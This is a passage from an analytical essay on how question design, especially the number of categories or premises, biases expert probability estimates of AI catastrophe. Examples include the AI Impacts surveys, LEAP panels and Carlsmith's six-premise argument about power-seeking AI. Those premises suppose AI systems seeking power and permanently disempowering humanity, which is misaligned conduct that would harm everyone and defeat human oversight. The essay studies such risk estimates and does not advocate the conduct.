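A catch-all also doesn't stop the other scenarios from overlapping. A war provoked by influence-seeking AI systems would fit two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged that their scenarios were not fully exclusive. Their definition of an AI catastrophe was also unclear. It covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, which technically included a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if someone had built one. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett intended to include such cases but agreed that their instructions should have said so. Respondents who interpreted the definition differently were dividing up different sets of possibilities.

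### Balancing good and bad outcomes

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers about a broader set of outcomes. Its survey asks them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means for 2,704 respondents. These are the newest published figures, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon". The last column of the table shows the average beliefs that the means would imply if w were 0.8.

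| Long-run effect | Median | Mean | Implied belief if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 6% |

Three of the five means are within three points of the equal share of 20%, but the mean for "extremely bad" is 9%, less than half that share. In the mixture model, a mean this low requires a w of at least 0.55, because otherwise the equal share alone would contribute more than 9%. The bias must therefore have been weaker than it was for the students judging the NASDAQ, whose w was 0.5. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both extremes, so the other 36% gave zero to at least one. In the mixture model, nobody with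 a w below 1 would give a zero, so those respondents either were not influenced by the list or followed some other rule.

The list has two good outcomes, two bad ones and a neutral one, so its ignorance priors are 40% for a good outcome and 40% for a bad one. If researchers think a good outcome much more likely than a bad one, a symmetrical list will make them look less optimistic than they are, even though it looks fair. If w is 0.8, the means of 52% for good outcomes and 27% for bad ones would imply beliefs of 55% and about 24%.

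An uneven list can even change whether good or bad outcomes appear more likely. On the AI Impacts list, someone with a w of 0.8 who believes that a good outcome has a 45% chance and a bad one 40% would give good outcomes 44% and bad ones 40%. If the organisers split each of the two bad categories in half, the list would have seven categories, four of them bad, and the same person would give good outcomes 41.7% and bad ones 43.4%. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A figure like this is especially sensitive to how many categories are on each side.

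A symmetric list is still a sensible default for comparing good and bad outcomes, because it does not favour either side in advance. It is less useful when the main purpose is to measure the risk of extinction, which here shares one of the five categories with all other "extremely bad" outcomes.

The list has at least stayed the same, so a change in the partition cannot explain differences in the answers from year to year. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2% in a separate 2019 survey that used the same five outcomes. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Comparisons with other surveys are less secure. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts gave about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. The 2023 means for those two categories add up to 27%, but the two surveys covered different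 groups of people in different years.

### Comparing the list with direct questions about extinction

AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three direct questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents who treat their question as having two possible outcomes have an ignorance prior of 50%, compared with 20% for "extremely bad" in the list. Partition dependence should therefore make answers to the direct questions higher than the probabilities given for "extremely bad".

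| Question (2023) | Ignorance prior | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of five: "extremely bad" | 20% | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or loss of power | 50% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 50% | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 50% | 5% | 14.4% |

All three means are higher than the mean for the list. For the first direct question, the gap is 7.2 points, or 24% of the 30-point gap between the ignorance priors, about the same as for the decision analysts. If the partition caused the whole 7.2-point gap, w would be 0.76 and the average underlying belief would be about 5.5%, lower than either published mean.

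But the medians show a much smaller effect. If every respondent had a w of 0.76, a median of 5% in the list would correspond to a median of about 12% on the direct question, but the actual median was 5%. A pull toward 1/2 might have affected only a minority of respondents, enough to raise the mean but not the median. Random error could have had a similar effect.

The questions differ in more than their partitions. Only the list is conditional on machines eventually outperforming people at everything, which should raise the probability of an extreme outcome. People may also disagree about which disasters count as "extremely bad". Finally, respondents saw the list first and a direct question at the end of the survey, so some may have repeated their earlier answer, which would hide an effect of the partition.

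Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the direct questions as mostly consistent, and close to those for the list. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or a similar loss of power. AI Impacts treats the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% risk as robust because it holds for all four questions. That is reasonable for the median, but the averages range from 9% to 19.4%, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranges from 38% for the list to 51% for the question about human inability to control AI.

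Answers to the direct questions also show that partitions are not the only thing that can distort stated probabilities. Humans' inability to control AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the question that named this cause received higher answers. AI Impacts assigned the three direct questions at random, but all three are two-way questions, so the difference between their answers does not measure partition dependence. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine, as support theory would predict.

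To isolate the effect of the partition, AI Impacts would need to use the same assumption and the same description of the outcome in both versions. It could ask some respondents for the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run effect, ask others to divide 100% among the five effects, and compare only their first answers.

### The three progress scenarios in LEAP

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, about the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first surveys. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. An equal split would give each scenario 33.3%. On average, experts gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49%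 for moderate progress. In a related survey, economists gave 39% to slow, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid progress.

Even the slow scenario included considerable progress. In it, AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

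A critic objected that the slowest option assumed too much progress, because no option described stagnation and respondents might infer from the label "slow" that they should expect at least that much. One of the report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the *best* match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The author added that more scenarios would make the survey more complete but also longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. Other LEAP questions covered a wider range of possibilities, and some panelists thought that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

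Progress in software has weakened part of the objection. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) mentions a May 2026 test in which an Anthropic model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert about three hours, and models have improved since. The objection to the list's design, however, does not depend on how fast AI advances. The "best match" instruction makes the list formally complete, but respondents have to remember it after reading several pages of description.

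Adding a fourth scenario, "little or no progress", would put two of the four scenarios at the slow end of the range. If we treat the experts' answers as probabilities and assume a w of 0.8, the total for slow progress or less would rise from 28% to 31%, and the answer for rapid progress would fall from 23% to 21%. These changes are small. Omitting the scenario may matter more by influencing what respondents take to be a normal amount of progress.

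LEAP, however, asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so that it could check the forecasts later. The answers were therefore not really probabilities of the scenarios, though the report originally presented them that way. After critics pointed out the difference, the researchers corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress.

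An expert's probability for a scenario can be far from the share of panelists they expect to choose it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. This is the best answer if the organisers score forecasts by squared error, as LEAP did. If they used absolute error, the best answer would be 10%. At least one experienced forecaster admitted answering the wrong question, so the published averages may combine answers to different questions.

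This makes partition dependence hard to detect in the results. Someone who expects the panel to be divided should give the three scenarios similar percentages, even without a bias toward equal shares. Murphy and colleagues found that across all their questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Either disagreement or uncertainty could produce an average close to one third.

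A better question would ask for the probability that each scenario will receive the most votes, and organisers could still check the answers. They could also ask directly how likely each scenario is, and accept that nobody can score those answers objectively. A later LEAP question came close to the first approach by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this as AI that can outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

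LEAP has also used a scale that gives more room to people who expect AI to have little effect. The Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In April and May 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 or below.

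Merging levels also changes the ignorance prior. The six lowest levels have a combined prior of 60% if a questionnaire lists all ten levels separately, but 20% if it merges those six into one category, leaving five categories in total. Keeping the same scale makes changes over time easier to interpret. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

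In the discussion of the three scenarios, one of the report's authors said that LEAP was including tests of framing and would publish more about them. The 2026 summary reports no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. The progress question would suit such a test well, because LEAP could give a random half of its panel a fourth scenario with little or no progress and ask everyone for plain probabilities.

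## Breaking an AI risk argument into premises

Adding yes/no premises to a chain biases the resulting probability toward a lower number. The ignorance prior for n premises is (1/2)^n, which is 12.5% for three, 1.6% for six and 0.1% for ten.

### How the number of premises changes the estimate

The respondent in the earlier example believes that an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and has a w of 0.8. If the organisers split the question into six premises that this person finds equally likely, each assuming that the earlier ones are true, the person's belief in each premise must be 68.1%, because six such numbers multiply to 10%. The mixture model takes a weighted average of belief and an equal share, so it predicts an answer of 0.8 × 68.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 64.5%, for each premise. Multiplying the six answers gives 7.2%.

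The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of premises. The last column uses the log-odds model instead, with a λ of 0.8.

| Premises | Ignorance prior for the chain | Belief in each premise | Answer for each premise (mixture model) | Estimate of catastrophe (mixture model) | Estimate of catastrophe (log-odds model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (asked directly) | 50% | 10% | 18% | 18% | 14.7% |
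| 2 | 25% | 31.6% | 35.3% | 12.5% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 46.4% | 47.1% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 79.4% | 73.5% | 4.6% | 5.4% |

These figures follow from the assumed values of w and λ and are not survey findings.

In the table, the bias raises the estimate when there are few premises and lowers it when there are many. If the overall belief is P and the n premises are equally likely, the belief in each is P^(1/n). A pull toward 1/2 raises answers below 1/2, lowers answers above it, and leaves 1/2 unchanged. The bias therefore changes direction when P^(1/n) = 1/2, or n = log2(1/P). For a belief of 10%, log2(10) is about 3.3, so the bias raises the estimate with up to three premises and lowers it with four or more. The crossover is the same in the log-odds model, which also leaves an answer of 50% unchanged.

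Organisers can't use this rule to choose a number of premises that cancels the bias, because they would need to know P, which is what they are trying to find out. Respondents also have different beliefs, so the same chain raises some estimates and lowers others:

| Underlying belief | Bias changes direction at | Asked directly (w = 0.8) | Six premises (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 premises | 10.1% | 0.2% |
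| 1% | 6.6 premises | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 3.3 premises | 18% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 1 premise | 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.3 premises | 74% | 44% |

In the mixture model, splitting the argument into six premises hardly changes the estimate of someone who believes the risk is 1%, but almost halves that of someone who believes it is 80%. Even a person certain of catastrophe would answer only 90% for each premise, and six such answers multiply to 53%. A long chain of premises could therefore make the most worried respondents look much less worried than they are.

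The rule is only approximate if some premises are much more likely than others. Suppose the person with a 10% belief is certain of five premises and gives the sixth a 10% chance. The model predicts five answers of 90% and one of 18%, which multiply to 10.6%, slightly above the person's belief, whereas six equally likely premises would have lowered the estimate to 7.2%.

### Asking about separate routes to disaster

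A questionnaire may instead ask about several routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. The bias then works in the opposite direction. If a respondent believes the overall risk is 10%, split among five independent and equally likely routes, each route has a probability of about 2.1%. With a w of 0.8, the mixture model predicts an answer of 11.7% for each route. The chance of avoiding all five is then 0.883^5, or about 54%, so the implied risk of disaster is about 46%. Adding the five answers would give 58%.

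This has the same structure as the premise chain, except that survival is now the outcome that requires several conditions. Humanity has to avoid all five routes, so the ignorance prior for survival is (1/2)^5, or about 3%.

| Separate routes | Estimate of disaster (mixture model, w = 0.8) | Estimate of disaster (log-odds model, λ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 26% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 46% | 20% |
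| 10 | 68% | 23% |

The two models gave similar results for premise chains, but their results differ by a factor of more than two when there are five or more routes, because only the mixture model gives every route a probability of at least 10%. So the direction of this bias is much more certain than its size.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith used a chain of premises to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. The table gives Carlsmith's probabilities and those of a group of superforecasters who reviewed the report in 2023. Each probability assumes all the earlier premises are true.

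| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
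| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith presents the 5% as a rough and unstable estimate. Lower and higher probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

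Carlsmith knew that the number of premises might affect the answer, and restated the argument in an appendix with only three. This version drops the premise about incentives and merges the last three premises into one. The probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If Carlsmith's underlying belief were 5% and w were 0.8, the mixture model would predict about 6% for three equally likely premises and 4% for six. The actual difference is small and in the opposite direction, but this is not evidence against the bias, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent. Carlsmith also warns that being used to the six premises makes the appendix a weak check.

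The appendix also reverses the wording. For example, it replaces a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build with a 60% chance that they won't be. In this form, the argument implies a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Reversing the wording cannot remove partition dependence, because yes and no each have an ignorance prior of 1/2. The catastrophe still requires six particular answers, so its ignorance prior is still 1/64.

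Nate Soares made this objection to the reversed version in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith replied that he meant the reversed version to counter a different bias, in which people see scepticism as a virtue and so give a low probability to whatever claim they are judging.

We can estimate how far a pull toward 1/2 could have distorted the original 5% by using the models to infer the underlying beliefs from the stated answers. In the mixture model, Carlsmith's answer of 95% for the last premise requires a w of at least 0.9. If w was 0.9 for every premise, the underlying beliefs multiply to 5.6%. The answer of 80% requires only a w of at least 0.6. If w was 0.6 for the first five premises and the last answer was unbiased, the beliefs multiply to 5.9%. The log-odds model with a λ of 0.8 gives 5.5%.

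These corrections are small because Carlsmith gave two premises only 40%, so a pull toward 1/2 would have raised those answers while lowering the other four. On these models, partition dependence explains very little of the gap between Carlsmith's first estimate and the later figure of more than 10%.

### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, also asked outside reviewers for their probabilities. It instructed them, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to read the report first and then give rough probabilities for imprecisely worded claims, so they had seen Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own. Of the 11 reviewers who used all or most of the six premises, four gave the second premise 80%, the same as Carlsmith, which could reflect agreement, anchoring or both.

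The reviewers disagreed widely, with answers for the disempowerment premise ranging from below 1% to 95%. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, found it hard to give a probability for the report's central hypothesis because it was unclear which outcomes would count as permanent disempowerment. A respondent who is unsure what the event includes may lean more heavily on the ignorance prior, and thinking carefully about AI does not resolve that uncertainty.

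Nine reviewers gave all six probabilities and an overall estimate. Eight of the overall estimates were within one percentage point of the product of the six probabilities, so those reviewers had probably multiplied. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%. Kokotajlo worried that multiplying many stages gives too low a result, but also wanted to give some weight to more pessimistic people's views, so the 21-point gap does not measure only the effect of breaking the argument into premises.

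Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, ran the 2023 exercise. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's reasoning on a shared platform and updated their answers. Their questionnaire was almost the same as the reviewers', but had an extra question, which appears in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, about whether the product of a forecaster's six answers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

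This question was useful, but it was a poor test. Forecasters were told beforehand why multiplying might give too low a number, which could have encouraged them to report a higher direct estimate. They had also just worked through the premises, so their direct estimates were not independent of the premises.

As a group, the superforecasters gave 1% for the whole argument, about five times the product of their medians for the premises. A gap like this can arise even if each forecaster's overall estimate equals the product of their own answers, so it doesn't show that splitting the argument into premises lowered their estimate by a factor of five. Suppose three forecasters answer two premises with 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, which have a median of 9%.

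Partition dependence might also have helped make the direct answer higher than the product, because a single question has a much higher ignorance prior (1/2) than a chain of six premises (1/64). The pull toward 1/2 on each premise should have raised the product too, since 0.2% is well below 1/64. With a λ of 0.8, the log-odds model implies that the underlying beliefs multiply to only 0.09%, and it predicts that someone with that belief would answer about 0.4% if asked directly.

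The superforecasters also answered a shorter set of questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is 12 times the product of the six medians. Using fewer steps may have raised the result, but the shorter set also allowed 130 more years for a catastrophe and did not require it to happen in the way Carlsmith describes.

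### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many critics of premise chains allege a more general error, the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone makes a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, introduced the name in 2016 and used a political forecast as his main example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and given each a 50% chance, which implied about 2% overall.

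By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Silver's six answers all matched the ignorance prior of 50%, but this does not prove that he treated each stage as a toss-up. One forecast that turned out badly also cannot show that forecasts made in stages are usually too low.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and they prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. Only the third resembles partition dependence. Yudkowsky adds that warnings about overconfidence can make this third mistake worse, because people become reluctant to answer 90% or more even when they should. To give a conclusion a 90% probability, someone must give each of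 ten equally likely premises about 99%. If they feel uncomfortable going above 95% and stop there, the product falls to about 60%.

Carlsmith's reviewers may have preferred moderate numbers. About two-thirds of the 64 probabilities they gave for the six premises were between 20% and 80%, and eight were exactly 50%. But people who were uncertain about the premises would give moderate numbers too. Many of the other answers were extreme, with the lowest at 0.1% and the highest above 99%, so the reviewers were willing to use the ends of the scale.

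Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith's 5%, which he worried mostly reflected the structure of the argument. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will end up near 1/64 with six premises and near 1/8 with three, and 5% lies between the two.

Soares also tried both versions, and answered 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises, which multiply to 77%. Soares then predicted a lower result from the six-premise version, and got 69%. In the mixture model with equally likely premises, a belief of 85% in the conclusion and a w of 0.93 would produce both results, so even a weak pull toward 1/2 could explain the difference. However, Soares gave two of the six premises 100%, which is impossible in the mixture model unless w is 1. One person's quick test of a prediction they had just made is also weak evidence.

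Soares's larger complaint was that the argument makes catastrophe depend on many conditions, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. One could as easily say that survival requires at least 20 more years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Soares offered 50%, 75% and 60% as answers that a cautious person might give, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The ignorance prior for survival is 1/8 in this chain and 63/64 in Carlsmith's.

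Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report and estimated the risk at 30%, raised a related objection. Carlsmith asks how the world might reach a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather ask how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. He argued that asking about catastrophe leads people to imagine one dangerous system or group of systems, when safety requires that *no* developer ever deploys one. If that is hard to achieve, very high probabilities for some of the premises may be correct, even though they feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a safe state matters, but thought that a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many unrelated risks.

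### Replies in defence of premises

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is valid in itself. The probability that claims A, B and C are all true equals the probability of A, times the probability of B if A is true, times the probability of C if A and B are true. So if a respondent gives the right probability at each step, the product is right however many steps there are.

Carlsmith also points out that using very few premises, or none, can hide how many things have to happen. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith argued that claims differ in how many separate conditions they really involve, and that a good argument should make this number clear without inflating it. In Carlsmith's example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you really does involve several conditions. Someone who judged it as a single story might give it far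 too high a probability. People also tend to overestimate how often a dispute or crisis will lead to something dramatic, so some forecasters recommend breaking questions into steps.

Soares's own example has the weakness that critics find in Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three of the conditions Soares listed hold, for instance if there are fewer than 20 years to prepare but the technical problem is easy. If so, Soares's 22.5% is too low an estimate of survival, just as Carlsmith's 5% is too low an estimate of catastrophe if catastrophe can happen when some of his six premises are false.

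Critics of pessimistic arguments have made the reverse objection, that listing many routes to disaster, each with a small but not negligible probability, can make disaster look almost inevitable. Even without numbers, readers may infer a high total from the length of the list. Similarly, if developers must solve two dozen problems at the first attempt and have a 95% chance with each, their chance of solving them all is only 29%, assuming the problems are independent. A similar list of things that an image generator must learn to draw, such as hands, birds and pleasing combinations of colour, would once have made success look unlikely, but systems learned them together.

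A more recent dispute concerns a five-stage estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gave a 90% chance that someone will build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training won't align them with human interests, a 30% chance that better methods will also fail, a 40% chance that nobody will shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they will then be able to kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog accepted that reasoning in stages can go wrong but denied that it had here, because each probability assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed.

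Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that intending to condition on earlier stages is not enough, and objected in particular to taking a moderate "outside view" of each step. Harms gave the example of someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years. An answer of 99% sounds safe for any single year, but giving it for all 100 years implies a 63% chance of extinction.

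Partition dependence does not explain the blogger's low estimate, because removing the pull toward 1/2 would lower it further. With a w of 0.8, the mixture model would reduce it from 2.6% to about 2%, and the log-odds model would do the same. Three of the five answers were at or below 40%, and the bias would have raised these. If the true risk is much higher, as Harms believes, the blogger more likely did not adjust enough for the earlier stages, left out some routes, or was wrong about AI.

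Breaking up the question is useful even if nobody trusts the product of the probabilities, because it shows disagreements that an overall estimate doesn't. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, yet they gave Carlsmith's first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They thought dangerous systems were more likely, but that the damage was much less likely to become large or permanent.

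### Conditioning and missing routes

A pull toward 1/2, a failure to condition and missing routes have different causes and can have very different effects, though critics often treat them as parts of one fallacy. An invented example lets us compare them.

Suppose that making AI safe is either easy or hard, with a 50% chance of each. Three safeguards must fail for a catastrophe to happen. If the problem is hard, each has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before we know whether any have failed, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. But if one fails, the problem is probably hard, so the chance that the next will fail rises to 82%. If that fails too, the chance that the last will fail rises to 89%.

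| Safeguard | Correct answer | Correct answer with a pull toward 1/2 (w = 0.8) | Answer that ignores earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fails | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second fails, if the first did | 82% | 75.6% | 50% |
| Third fails, if the first two did | 89% | 81.2% | 50% |
| All three fail | 36.5% | 30.7% | 12.5% |

In this example, ignoring the earlier failures causes a much larger error than a moderate pull toward 1/2. A respondent who ignores them also gives the same answers as one who relies entirely on the ignorance prior, so nobody could identify the cause from the answers alone. If the safeguards were independent, ignoring earlier failures would not be an error, because they would be no reason to change the later probabilities. A pull toward 1/2 could still distort those probabilities.

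Conditioning properly is difficult because we have to imagine being surprised. For example, a respondent who thinks trillion-dollar damage from AI is unlikely must imagine that it has happened, then decide what else would probably be true. Yudkowsky suggests that people update less when they imagine an unlikely event than when they see it happen. In Fox and Levav's experiments, people also used a condition to rule out possibilities and then counted the rest incorrectly.

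Soares argued that if the first few steps of someone's argument come true, we should trust the reasoning behind the remaining steps more. Carlsmith accepted this and considered raising the probability of the fifth premise, because in worlds with trillion-dollar damage, humanity may also lose control entirely. But some premises may be almost independent. Carlsmith saw little connection between how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, apart from the possibility that a person who was right about one would also be right about the other.

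Missing routes to catastrophe are a separate problem because they do not distort the answers. In the invented example, 36.5% is the correct probability that all three safeguards fail. If there is another 5% chance of a catastrophe in which at least one safeguard works, the total risk is 41.5%. Even correct answers to all three questions would leave out that 5%.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the six premises give only a lower limit for the risk from power-seeking AI. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. Harms thought Bentham's Bulldog's five stages omitted more, including people misusing an obedient AI and humans losing influence gradually. The blogger had given misuse a separate probability of 8%, about three times the 2.6% that the five stages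 produced. The 2.6% therefore leaves out part of the total risk from AI, even if all five answers were right.

A questionnaire can cover missing routes by asking for the probability of a catastrophe in which at least one premise is false. But that question has its own ignorance prior. In the mixture model with a w of 0.8, someone who thinks the answer is 1% would give 10.8%, and this error could easily be larger than the error the premises had introduced.

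### Low answers to yes/no questions

The superforecasters' median for disempowerment was 5%, even after assuming that AI had already caused over $1 trillion of damage. If people were strongly drawn to 1/2, they would rarely give such low answers to yes/no questions.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides further examples. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Experts gave separate answers for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one in which it progresses rapidly:

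| AI catastrophe by | Experts' median if progress is slow | Experts' median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2% and 10% are answers to different conditional questions, so they are not the two ends of a range for the overall risk.

These experts were willing to give high numbers for some events. Their median was 62% for a smaller AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave this event 70% and the public 35%. The ignorance prior is 50% for a yes/no question about either size of event, so most of the difference between 62% and 1% or 5% must come from what the experts believe about the events.

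The low medians are strong evidence against the mixture model with a w of 0.8 for everyone, because that model allows no answer below 10%. A median of 5% requires a w of at least 0.9 for the typical respondent, and a median of 0.08% requires one above 0.998. The prediction that someone with a 10% belief will answer 18% when asked directly may therefore be too high for experts like these. The figure of 46% for five separate routes may also be too high, because it depends on people giving each unlikely route more than 10%.

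They are weaker evidence against partition dependence in general. A pull toward 1/2 that affected only a minority of the panel would barely change the median. Experts also may not have used a two-way partition, just as many people who read the two-way question about Sunday's weather thought of all seven days. An expert who compares AI with many other possible causes of mass death, or thinks of how rare such events have been, starts from a number far below 1/2.

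Under the log-odds model, even very low answers can have a large proportional bias. The experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, a fivefold difference. If λ were 0.8, those answers would correspond to beliefs of about 0.8% and 6%, an almost eightfold difference. Nobody has measured λ for this panel, so these figures only illustrate beliefs that would be consistent with the low answers.

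Experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The researchers divided each person's answer for AI by their answer for all causes. The median share for AI was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Asking separately about pandemics, nuclear war and other causes could make AI's share look smaller, because it would tend to raise the total for those causes.

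## Choosing ranges, dates and answer formats

A quantity, such as the year in which AI will match human ability, has no categories until someone divides it into ranges. These ranges form a partition, and each has the same ignorance prior whether it covers five years or fifty. Dividing a period into more ranges therefore raises the total probability people assign to it. Fox and Clemen found the same effect with share indexes.

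### Two sets of arrival dates

Suppose a questionnaire asks when AI will first be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One respondent believes there is a 40% chance of this before 2040, a 25% chance between 2040 and 2059, and a 35% chance that it will come later or never. The organisers could offer either of these sets of ranges:

- before 2030; 2030–2034; 2035–2039; 2040–2059; 2060 or later, or never
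- before 2040; 2040–2059; 2060–2079; 2080–2099; 2100 or later, or never

Both sets have five ranges, but three fall before 2040 in the first set and only one does in the second. The table shows the mixture model's predictions with w = 0.8.

| Period | Underlying belief | Finer early ranges: ignorance prior / answer | Finer late ranges: ignorance prior / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 40% | 60% / 44% | 20% / 36% |
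| 2040–2059 | 25% | 20% / 24% | 20% / 24% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 35% | 20% / 32% | 60% / 40% |

News reports often quote the year by which the chance reaches 50%. If we spread the probability for 2040–2059 evenly over those 20 years, this respondent's true date is 2048. The finer early ranges would move it to 2045 and the finer late ranges to late 2051. If w were 0.5, as it was for the students judging the NASDAQ, the two dates would be 2040 and 2057.

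Narrow ranges give organisers more detail about the period that interests them most, but they also lead respondents to give that period more probability. Ranges of equal length do not solve the problem, because organisers still have to decide where the list starts and stops. If each range is a decade, adding five more at the far end would lead respondents to give the distant future more probability.

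### What happened when researchers changed the ranges in inflation surveys

Several central banks ask households to divide 100% among ranges of inflation for the next 12 months. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, tested 13 versions of this question on 1,301 Americans, around 100 per version, in December 2021, when annual inflation was about 7%. The standard version, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has ten ranges, five for inflation and five for deflation (falling prices). The ranges nearest zero are two percentage points wide, those farther out are four points wide, and the two at the ends have no outer limit.

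Four of the versions moved every boundary up or down by the same amount. This kept ten ranges but changed how many covered deflation.

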